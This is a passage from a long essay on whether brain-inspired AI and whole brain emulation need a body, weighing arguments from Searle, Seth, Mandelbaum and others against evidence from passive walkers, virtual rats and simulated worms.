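Landgrebe and Smith also assume that a machine could match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Brain-inspired AI doesn't need to do this, just as a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without modelling an accountant. Their conclusion is about intelligent performance, so a machine that performs well enough would refute it. One chapter argues that machines will not master human language, and language models have since become fluent in it. Landgrebe and Smith could say that fluency is not mastery,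 but machines are much closer to mastery than they were in 2022.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman's 2022 paper *How Organisms Come to Know the World* offers a different argument, based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. An engine block is meant to power a car, but it could also hold down papers or crack a coconut. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what the agent wants, what it can do and what else is nearby. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think general intelligence requires the ability to find new uses. They argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities someone has already defined, and therefore that no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

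The weak step is the one about algorithms, since a program can produce things that nobody listed. A few lines of code can print whole numbers that no one has written down. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that these numbers are all of one predefined kind, whereas a new use brings in a new kind of property. But the programmers of an emulation define neurons rather than uses. When someone first thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block, their neurons follow the same rules as before. If the model neurons follow those rules too, the emulation could have the same idea. To rule this out, a critic would have to show that computers cannot simulate neurons closely enough, which does not follow from the impossibility of listing uses.

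The argument does reveal a risk in virtual worlds. If designers give a virtual engine block a name and a picture but no weight, hardness or edges, nobody can crack a coconut on it. A more detailed simulation would allow solid objects to be used in ways the designers never considered. A robot body would avoid the problem, because the real world would supply the affordances.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, like Landgrebe and Smith, argue about whether machines can perform intelligently. They also hold that only organisms have goals of their own. This claim concerns mental states and depends on the enactive argument about autopoiesis, not on whether an object's possible uses can be listed.

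### Searle's room with a body and a brain

John Searle grants that a program might reproduce human behaviour perfectly, but argues that it would still understand nothing. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to software by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could infer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger.

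Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, recognizing them only by their shapes. People outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and his responses as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, or for any other state with intentionality, meaning a state that is about something.

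One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Supporters of what Searle calls the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that they are already conceding that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. He concludes that a robot body adds no understanding.

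The brain simulator reply is closer to whole brain emulation. It supposes that the program simulates the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. A man follows English instructions for opening and closing the valves, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he finds it absurd to suppose that the two together do. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of firings but lack the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

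The combination reply brings all of this together in a robot that is in effect an embodied emulation. A computer in its skull runs a program that simulates all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to think the robot had a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he says that if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would give up the idea and regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

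This answer is less convincing than the original story. The man in the robot does the job of a computer's processor, but the claim is that the emulated speaker understands Chinese, not the processor. In his memorizing argument, Searle assumes that nothing inside the man can understand more than he does. But something that runs inside a system can have abilities that the system otherwise lacks. For example, a laptop that emulates an old games console can play games that the laptop's own software can't run. Searle could reply that playing a game is not understanding, but then he needs a separate reason to think that the emulated speaker doesn't understand.

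The scale of the task also makes our intuition about the room hard to trust. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking neural network, a man who performed one operation a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to simulate one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. This doesn't show that the process would involve understanding.

Searle accepts that a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and he regards it as an empirical question whether one with a different chemistry might too. But he doesn't say which causal powers a system needs in order to think. Chalmers's gradual replacement argument makes this omission a problem, because each chip has the same effects on its neighbours as the neuron it replaced. Searle has to say that the chips lack some further power, and his argument gives no way to identify it.

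Searle's argument concerns human-like mental states, and in places consciousness, rather than performance. He stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so a machine that lacks understanding in his sense need not make mistakes, and his argument can't explain why one does. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, nonetheless argues that AI systems make errors because computation cannot understand anything. Bishop also wrote that AI had made almost no progress in applying knowledge from one domain to another, which is no longer true.

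### Storms and sums

Searle supports his argument with the comparison to a simulated storm, and adds that a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* offers two counterexamples: a simulated calculator, which really adds, and an emulated Atari console, on which you can really play its games.

Searle wouldn't accept even a calculator as an example of thinking. If you type "2 plus 2" into a computer, he says, it prints "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4. He may be right, but anyone who needs the total can still use the answer. "Doing arithmetic" can mean producing the right answers or knowing what they mean, and a simulated calculator does the first.

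Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, tests whether a simulation of something is an example of it by asking whether the thing depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Digestion fails this test because metal parts that affected one another in the same pattern as those of a digestive system wouldn't break down any food. Storms also fail because they need water and wind. Adding passes, and Chalmers argues that minds do too, mainly on the basis of the gradual replacement argument.

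Intelligent performance seems to be like adding, in that a system that accurately simulates it is also doing it. Seth, who is sceptical about machine consciousness, agrees that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is largely a matter of what a system can do. If functionalism is true, beliefs and memories are also like adding in this way.

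It is harder to say whether simulating a brain would produce consciousness. Some philosophers say that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people caught in it. Seth replies that this assumes simulated people would feel anything, which is the point in dispute. But Searle's comparison has the same weakness, since it will persuade only someone who already thinks that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, as wetness depends on water.

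Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady, is an intermediate case between a storm, which a computer can only simulate, and a sum, which it can actually do. A simulated governor attached to a simulated engine won't control any real machinery. But if engineers connect the program to a speed sensor and a motor on a real steam valve, it will keep a real engine steady. The program is then a governor, although it has no spinning arms. A brain emulation in a robot body could likewise do real work, whether or not it felt anything.

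### Seth's case for living brains

Seth gives reasons to think that consciousness is more like a storm. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Searle used the same name for his own view that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology. Seth doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, and he allows that life might not have to be carbon-based.

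Part of his case is that a brain's activity may not be separable from its material. Engineers design computers so that the same software gives the same result on different machines. This requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth contrasts this with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's recent idea of "mortal computation", which can't be separated from the particular hardware that performs it. Seth infers from the brain's low energy use that any computations it performs are probably mortal. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could copy a program from a brain and run it elsewhere, but an emulation would simulate the hardware as well. Seth answers that the simulation would carry out different computations and might not be exact.

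Seth also gives examples of how closely a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry. Many neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes may protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. He uses these examples against the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. If no chip could do exactly what a neuron does, the person's behaviour would change as the neurons were replaced, and there would be no reason to insist that their consciousness stayed the same.

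These examples make a perfect silicon neuron look unlikely, but they don't show how much of the chemistry matters to the mind. That depends on whether the brain has the scale separation that the 2008 roadmap assumes. Seth points out that computers have it by design, while brains may have little or none. Researchers have begun to develop ways of measuring it, for example by testing whether interfering with the finer details gives any further control over the large-scale outcome. Experiments may therefore eventually show how much detail an emulation can leave out.

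Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. In Seth's view, what we experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. Some of the signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts these mainly to keep the body's condition within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. Every cell, including every neuron, also works to stay alive, so he suggests that consciousness is rooted in the way living things maintain themselves. This is more informative than Searle's appeal to unnamed causal powers because it links particular features of experience to particular features of life.

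Commentators on Seth's article disagree about whether the link is strong enough. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive processing is probably a mistake. One reason for concern is that Baltieri and colleagues showed that Watt's governor can also be described as minimizing its prediction errors, and nobody thinks the governor feels anything. Seth therefore has to rely on something else about living things, such as their metabolism, to explain why they are conscious and the governor is not.

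In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious thing can be made of. The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* criticizes biological naturalists more generally for not always making clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

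Seth acknowledges that his arguments don't disprove the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. But they show that this view is a substantial assumption, and an emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious only if it is true. If it is false and consciousness requires continuous electrical fields or very precise timing, engineers might be able to build hardware that physically has those features. Some neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on nervous systems, already use continuous signals. If consciousness requires metabolism, engineers would have to build something that was in some sense alive.

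Seth's argument is about consciousness. He also raises the possibility that some distinctively biological forms of intelligence could never be simulated well enough, but he presents this as a provocative suggestion, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Rejecting uploading while accepting computation

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini believes that brains compute but rejects mind uploading. According to Seth, Piccinini thinks neural computation uses both continuous and discrete signals, so it differs from what artificial neural networks do and depends more on the material that carries it out.

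In 2021 Piccinini argued that uploading requires three assumptions: that we can build realistic simulations of human brains, that these would have conscious minds like the originals', and that the original minds would survive in them. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. If he is right about the first, nobody will get an accurate copy of a particular person, but a less realistic model might still perform well. His objection to the third concerns personal identity and doesn't imply that the upload would be unintelligent or unconscious.

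His doubt about consciousness is the most important for emulation, because it is compatible with functionalism. He has developed a view called non-computational functionalism, on which mental states may depend on functions that are not computations. Seth gives digestion as an example of such a function. A stomach is defined by its job, which is to break down food. An artificial stomach could do that job, but a program alone could not. If consciousness is like this, functionalists are right that its role is what matters, but an emulation on an ordinary computer would still lack it. A supporter who expects an emulation to be conscious therefore has to defend functionalism and also show that computation alone can perform the functions on which consciousness depends.

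## The body as part of the design

Many roboticists and neuroscientists hold that intelligence depends partly on the body. On this view, a design copied from the brain alone is incomplete, but an artificial body can supply what is missing. This position is more moderate than the enactive view because it depends on what the body does, not on whether it is alive.

### Walking without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine whose gait comes from gravity and inertia alone. Someone starts it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settles into a steady walk. It walked at 0.46 metres per second on a 2.5 percent slope.

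McGeer explains the physics with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the impact removes a fixed fraction of the wheel's energy of motion, so on level ground the wheel soon stops. On a slope, the wheel also drops by the same height at each step, which adds a fixed amount of energy. If E is the energy just after one impact, the energy just after the next is

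E′ = r(E + D)

where r is the fraction that survives an impact and D is the energy gained on the way down. Suppose r is 0.8 and D is 25 units. A wheel with 100 units gains 25 and then loses a fifth of 125, which leaves it with 100 again. If a push raises its energy to 150, the next steps bring it down to 140, 132 and 126. If something slows it to 50, it recovers to 60, 68 and 74, provided it still has enough energy to tip over each spoke. The wheel returns to its steady speed although no part of it measures speed.

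McGeer then keeps only two of the spokes, gives them curved feet, and hinges them at the hip. While one leg rolls forward over its foot, the other swings like a pendulum in time to take the weight.

Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, built a more human-looking version, 85 centimetres tall, with arms as well as knees. It has no motor and no controller. All its power comes from its descent, so we can calculate the power from its mass m, its speed v, the slope θ and the acceleration due to gravity g:

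P = mgv sin θ = 4.8 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.51 m/s × sin 3.1° ≈ 1.3 watts

Honda's P3, a humanoid robot of the same period, weighed 130 kilograms and used about 2,000 watts to walk. That is more than 50 times as much power per kilogram, and more than 20 times the rate at which the muscles of a person that size do work. Collins and colleagues attribute some of the difference to friction, but much of it to the P3's motors, which forced its joints along planned paths instead of letting the legs swing.

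The passive walker's shape does jobs that sensors and motors would do in a conventional robot. An early version twisted as its legs swung, so Collins and colleagues attached each arm to the opposite leg, and the swinging arms cancelled the twist. They also curved the feet so that the machine tilted from side to side at the right moments as it rolled over them.

The walker can only walk down a suitable ramp, but its design also helps when engineers add motors. *Passive Dynamic Walking* compares such machines to the gliders that the Wright brothers mastered before they fitted an engine. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* describes a motorized version whose mechanical design made it relatively easy to write controllers for flat ground and a small uphill slope.

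### Whether the legs are computing

Roboticists often call this "morphological computation" and say that the walker offloads computation from its brain to its body. In *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), Müller and Hoffmann argue that this description is misleading. To use a physical object as a computer, someone has to encode a problem in its state, let it run, and read off the answer, as people do with a slide rule. Nobody reads an answer off the walker's legs, which only walk, just as Watt's governor only controls a valve.

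Müller and Hoffmann accept that bodies compute in a few cases. If engineers feed signals into a network of springs and weights, or even a bucket of water, its movement mixes the signals in complicated ways. A simple program can then learn to extract useful results from that movement. More often, though, the body makes control or perception easier without computing anything.

A housefly, for example, can judge how far away an object is from how fast its image moves across the eye, but the calculation also depends on the sine of the object's angle from the direction of flight. The light-sensitive cells are packed more closely towards the front of the eye, in a pattern that compensates for the sine, so the fly's brain can use the same simple motion detector across the whole eye.

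Suppose technicians copied the fly's brain perfectly and connected it to a camera with evenly spaced pixels. The copy would misjudge distances because the correction was in the fly's eye. The fly's body is therefore part of the design, but technicians could replace this part by building an eye with the right spacing or writing software that rearranged the camera's image.

An emulation in a virtual world needs the same replacements. A virtual body is possible, but it takes more computation than a real one because the computer has to calculate movements that a real body makes through its own mechanics, such as the swing of a leg.

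### Brooks and the case against central models

Rodney Brooks wanted to build intelligence starting with the body. Conventional robots of the 1980s used their sensors to build an internal model of their surroundings, used the model to plan what to do, and then carried out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed dividing the robot into activities instead, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering about. Each activity connects sensing directly to movement, and all run at once with little communication between them. Brooks's robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

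A robot called Allen shows how such activities can combine. One layer of its control system could steer it towards a place while a lower layer steered it away from obstacles. The upper layer had no direct information about what the lower one was doing. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, it tracked how far the robot had actually moved and sent down corrections. Brooks summed up the approach as "The world is its own best model," a line quoted in A History of AI.

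Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, also argued that the design of most computers, which keeps a central processor separate from memory, had shaped researchers' ideas about thought. If so, the similarity they saw between minds and computers came partly from the machines they happened to be using. This is a reason to distrust the similarity, but it doesn't disprove it.

Brooks's approach worked well for simple behaviour. In 1988, when NASA was considering how to explore other planets, he proposed sending swarms of small, cheap robots instead of one large rover. To show that this was practical, he built a walking robot called Genghis in twelve weeks with two people, using small model aeroplane motors. It weighed less than a kilogram and is now in the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, which introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

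But the approach did not lead from insect-like robots to human-like ones. A robot can check the position of a chair by looking at it, but someone planning a journey has to think about streets they can't see and trains that haven't arrived yet. The world can't serve as its own model of absent or future things. Brooks did not rule out models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him, and his statement that a robot may contain partial models of the world. This position is more plausible, but it leaves open how much modelling human-level intelligence requires, and the robots gave little evidence about that.

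*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that the agents have to be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper. This is a good reply because Brooks's reasons for avoiding out-of-date models apply to any agent whose surroundings keep changing, so they don't show that the agent needs a physical body.

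### Mitchell on intelligence and the brain

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that she thinks make researchers overconfident. One is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She traces it to the mid-twentieth-century view of the mind as an information processor, in which the body only delivers inputs and carries out outputs. Early AI researchers made this view explicit when they proposed that a symbol-manipulating system has everything general intelligence needs. Neural networks replaced the symbols, but Mitchell compares them to a brain in a vat because they take in data passively and don't act on the world through a body.

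Mitchell particularly objects to the idea that a machine with the brain's computing power would need only the right software to match human intelligence. One of her examples is Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, on which she comments, "No body needed!" Another is Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the largest networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that".

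The comment is a little unfair to Carlsmith, who was not trying to explain how to create the software and warned that it might be very hard. The passive walker suggests a more precise version of the complaint. If legs and eyes do work that the brain would otherwise have to do, an estimate based on the brain alone leaves that work out. However, the correction seems small. The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a body with all its muscles would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would add only a tenth to Carlsmith's figure, so if the body matters to intelligence, it must be mainly for some reason other than the computation it saves.

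Mitchell cites research indicating that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily ones. She also argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self are tightly connected with human intelligence, and that nobody knows whether they can be separated from it. She therefore doubts that an AI could be superintelligent while lacking ordinary common sense.

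This evidence is about how people think, and a machine might acquire abstract ideas in another way. The evidence still gives engineers a reason to expect trouble if they leave out the body. Mitchell presents her criticism as a reason for doubt, not proof. It applies more to brain-inspired AI than to brain emulation, because an emulation would inherit the links between thinking and moving.

### The embodied Turing test

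Some of the researchers who want AI to learn from brains have made a similar criticism. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "embodied Turing test" as a new goal for the field. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a person conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a human. To pass the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, must behave indistinguishably from the real animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

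The test would measure how well a system controls its body, handles objects and copes with new situations. Researchers could also adapt it to examine memory, learning over a lifetime or social behaviour. Zador and colleagues suggest starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. Scientists already have extensive recordings of these animals' behaviour to compare with the machine's, and measurements of their bodies and brains to guide its design.

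Zador and colleagues expect most of the work of building general AI to be matching the abilities of animals. They quote Hans Moravec's view that abstract thought is a recent trick that depends on much older skills of sensing and moving, and they infer that the step from an animal to a human would be comparatively small. Their argument has not held up well as a forecast of the order in which machines would gain abilities, since language models became highly capable before any machine could convincingly reproduce a squirrel's behavior. It may still be right about how human intelligence evolved.

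They also answer the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They point out that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds, while many AI researchers are trying to match people. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study how birds do it.

In 2023 no AI system was close to passing the test. Since then, progress has come mostly from virtual animals. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed fly body that can walk and fly in a physics simulator. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open platform for training virtual animals of various species to imitate recorded movements. Two of the platform's developers, Blake Richards and Bence Ölveczky, also signed the 2023 proposal.

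In 2020 researchers trained a neural network to control a realistic virtual rat body by rewarding it for completing tasks. The network completed the tasks, but often with movements no rat would make. Later networks learned to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review, reports that activity in one such network matched recordings from the rats' brains better than the alternative models did. But that network could only imitate, and others had difficulty applying what they had learned to new tasks.

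*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) introduces SCAMPER, a system that does both. A network first learns to reproduce the recorded movements. From this, the researchers derive one component that continues the current movement and another that switches between kinds of movement, as a real rat does when exploring. When the virtual rat has a task, a further network learns when to explore and when to pursue the goal. This matters when rewards are rare, because an animal that keeps repeating one movement may never find the first reward.

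The researchers let the virtual rat move at random in hundreds of five-second trials. With the switching component, its behaviour was about as varied as the real rats', and its movements stayed realistic. Without the component, its behaviour became equally varied only when the researchers added so much randomness that its movements looked less natural. The full system also learned to run, rear up on its hind legs and forage.

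This is progress towards the embodied Turing test, but movement is only a small part of how a rat behaves, and SCAMPER was not tested on building a nest or caring for young. *The embodied brain*, a January 2026 review by Wang-Chen and Ramdya, lists simplifications that are common in the field. Many virtual bodies consist of rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and the networks that control them often have little in common with real nervous systems. Water and air are also hard to simulate, which would be a serious problem for an artificial beaver.

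*Building a robotic self* points out that Turing's original test measured whether people attributed intelligence to a machine, not whether the machine was intelligent. Statistical comparisons with real animals, like those used for SCAMPER, depend less on people's impressions, but they can detect only the differences that researchers have chosen to measure.

### What an enactive critic would still miss

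Researchers in brain-inspired AI now commonly hold that the body matters. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton points out that almost everything the brain receives from the world, and everything it does to the world, passes through the body. She argues that models of the brain should therefore include feedback and the mechanics of a particular body.

This answer concedes part of the objection to brain-inspired AI by accepting that a brain's design is not enough by itself. But it rejects the claim that no artificial substitute could do what the body does. It seems right about intelligent performance. The passive walker and the virtual rat have artificial bodies that do some of what living bodies do, and nothing in the evidence suggests a point at which only a living body would work.

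An enactive critic objects instead that a robot has no living body, so nothing matters to it. De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009), in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, explain what embodied AI would need to satisfy such a critic. They start from Froese and Ziemke's principle that an agent must generate its own identity. The virtual rat doesn't do this. It forages because its designers reward it, and it will not starve if it fails.

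De Loor and colleagues add a requirement that they think Froese and Ziemke neglected. An artificial agent and its surroundings must change each other irreversibly, as organisms and their surroundings do. People make a path by walking, for example, and the path then affects where they walk. A virtual rat in an unchanging arena doesn't meet this requirement. An artificial beaver would come closer, because its dam would alter the stream and therefore what the beaver had to do next. Engineers can therefore meet at least part of the requirement, and they would have to do so to pass a demanding enough embodied Turing test.

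Self-maintenance is harder, though researchers have simulated simple cells that repair holes in their own membranes. Some of these models leave out part of the problem, because the programmers decide in advance where the membrane will be.

Suppose engineers gave the virtual rat a body that repaired itself in this way and fell apart if it stopped eating. *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, a 2026 paper, suggests that if consciousness depends mainly on closed loops between a cognitive system, its body and its world, then the system, body and world could all in principle be simulated. A critic who insists that self-maintenance must be physical would still deny that anything mattered to the rat, however well it performed.

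De Loor and colleagues don't expect machines to have first-hand experience, and call the idea "inaccessible, if not absurd". They propose that people take part in the machine's world and guide its development, so that person and machine create meaning together. This could make the machine's behaviour more meaningful to the people who deal with it, but it would not satisfy a critic who wants the machine to have concerns of its own, because the concerns might still belong only to the people.

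## What an emulation would have to include

The simplest reply to the embodied objection is to emulate the body too, along with any notebook or other tool that counts as part of the mind.

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) calls the embodied and extended mind theses a "relatively easy" problem for whole brain emulation, although he is sceptical about emulation for other reasons. If the theses are true, a brain in a vat could not think, but they restrict only the environment an emulation needs, not the hardware it runs on. He argues that anyone who could copy a whole brain would find it far easier to add substitutes for the senses and limbs and some objects to interact with.

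This works against critics who think the body matters because of what it does, but not against enactive critics, whose demand for self-maintenance restricts what the hardware can be. Mandelbaum also assumes that connecting a copied brain to a body would take little work, but recent research on fruit flies suggests otherwise.

### Detail below the wiring diagram

Mandelbaum thinks the brain is a bigger problem than the body. Much of the optimism about emulation comes from progress in mapping connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains, and he asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce someone's psychology. A connectome normally leaves out the direct electrical connections between neurons. It also doesn't record levels of serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how neurons respond. These chemicals can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts or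 switch a whole circuit on or off. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs that act on the same chemistry can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that supports Mandelbaum on this point. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals they release outside their synapses.

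Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists should look for the mind's functional parts below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Emulation would then need much more data than its supporters hope, and would be infeasible if it had to include every molecule. The alternative is Ned Block's biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience depends on the brain's particular machinery, including its constant conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. If Block is right, adding detail to a computer model would never make it conscious.

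One of Block's arguments comes from an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They can report only three or four of the twelve. But if the experimenter picks a row after the glimpse, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is, so they seem to have seen all twelve. Block infers that people experience more than they can report or use in reasoning, and therefore that consciousness can't simply be availability for those uses. This is a problem for some functionalist theories, but it doesn't show that biology is essential, because a good copy of the visual system would also hold twelve letters briefly and lose most of them before it could report them. Mandelbaum himself says only that the biological theory is still a live option.

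He also argues that an upload without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. It might then have no beliefs either, if a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. In practice, he concludes, even a billion such uploads would solve no problems, because none of them would be motivated to start.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about an economy of brain emulations, replied to Mandelbaum before the paper was published, in an Overcoming Bias post titled *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. Hanson agrees that nobody knows which things are conscious, and that emulation gets harder the more detail it needs. He says people have discussed both points for decades, and almost everyone expected that the pattern of connections would not be enough. But he rejects the conclusion about motivation.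 By his definition, an emulation has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so a company could hire, train and reward it as it would the original person. The company would not need to know whether the emulation's motivations were real, since employers don't know that about their present employees either.

A commenter on the post, a former student of Mandelbaum's, objected that Hanson had missed Mandelbaum's point, which was that a copy of the connectome alone would not behave like the original. One of Mandelbaum's examples is an upload that is a "sickly sloth" although the original person was full of energy.

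Hanson and Mandelbaum are largely talking about different machines. Hanson is right that a machine that behaved exactly like a person could do that person's job whether or not it felt anything, but a wiring diagram alone is unlikely to produce such a machine, as Mandelbaum argues. Mandelbaum's argument applies less to the plan in the 2008 roadmap, because most of the experts polled for the roadmap already expected to model more than the connections.

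Some of the missing detail comes from outside the brain. Mandelbaum mentions steroid hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and notes that testosterone levels help predict aggression. Engineers who modelled the brain's response to testosterone would also have to decide how much to supply and when, so the problem he calls hard includes part of the problem he calls easy.

### Where to stop copying

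*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) describes several places where technicians could stop copying. The copy could include the retinas and the spinal cord, up to the point where nerves leave the spine, or it could extend along the nerves to the muscles and sense organs. Linssen and Lemmens think that engineers could handle the signals at these boundaries, because nerves in the limbs use codes that are simpler and better understood than those deep in the brain. Some artificial limbs already use these simpler codes.

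The emulation could have a simulated body or a robot body. The computer running the brain model could control a robot body by radio from somewhere safe, so the person would survive if the robot were destroyed.

These choices give a range of possible emulations, from a brain alone to a brain with its own body and familiar surroundings.

| What technicians copy | What they supply for the rest | What the person might lose |
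|---|---|---|
| The brain | Nothing | Any way of sensing or acting |
| The brain | A generic spinal cord and body | Bodily skills learned by the original cord |
| The brain, spinal cord and retinas | A generic body | Their own build, strength and hormone levels |
| The whole body | A generic environment | Notebooks, reminders and a familiar home |
| The body and its usual surroundings | The rest of the world | Contact with anyone outside the copied surroundings |

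Each step down the table answers more of the embodied, embedded and extended objections, though none meets the enactive demand for physical self-maintenance.

Counting neurons makes the larger options look cheap. Zanichelli and colleagues give 80 billion for the human brain, and the 2008 roadmap gave about 13.5 million for the spinal cord. Estimates for the gut, which has a nervous system of its own, range from roughly 100 million to 600 million. If we take 500 million for the gut, the cord and gut together add

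(500 million + 13.5 million) ÷ 80 billion ≈ 0.6 percent

to the number of neurons in the brain. If every neuron costs the same to simulate, including them would raise the cost by less than one percent.

A model of the brain alone leaves out a much larger share of the nervous system in the small animals that researchers can already model than it does in a person. About half of a roundworm's 300 or so neurons lie outside the dense region in its head that serves as a brain. In a male fruit fly, the nerve cord that corresponds to our spinal cord has about 33,000 of the central nervous system's 166,000 neurons, or a fifth.

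Neuron counts understate the difficulty of adding a body. Glands contain few neurons, but their hormones reach the whole brain. An arm's weight and position affect whether a given nerve signal raises it, even though bones and tendons contain no neurons. The model must also connect each motor neuron to the right muscle with the right strength, and a brain scan doesn't contain that information. Getting ten thousand of these connections wrong, a tiny number compared with the brain's 80 billion neurons, could leave an emulated person unable to stand.

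### Worms with simulated bodies

The roundworm is the obvious animal to start with, because it is about a millimetre long and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. But the diagram leaves out much of what an emulation needs. OpenWorm, a project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. According to *OpenWorm*, an overview of the project, its developers treated the mechanics of the body as essential to understanding the worm in its environment. They joined a model of the nervous system to a model of a body moving through fluid or gel. By 2018, the simulated neurons could move the body, but its movements still did not affect the neurons. The developers also had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and had to estimate others from related channels in different species.

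In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) included signals in both directions between the worm's nervous system and its body. Their model converts the activity of 279 neurons into muscle forces, and those forces into the body's posture. Another procedure works backwards from external forces on the body to changes in the neurons. When they injected simulated currents into some of the neurons and pushed on the simulated body, the model produced movements typical of the worm.

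A more detailed model, BAAIWorm, followed in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it simulates 136 neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and using 14 types of ion channel. The worm's body has 96 muscles and is made of 3,341 small tetrahedra (triangular pyramids), so it can bend and stretch. The neurons and body form a closed loop, and the worm swims through simulated water along a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag.

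The developers compared five of the model's neurons with electrical recordings from real ones. For the network as a whole, they adjusted the connection strengths until pairs of neurons became active together about as much as in recordings from living worms. The match is rough, with a mean squared error of 0.076, whose square root gives a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and its developers tested it on only one behaviour.

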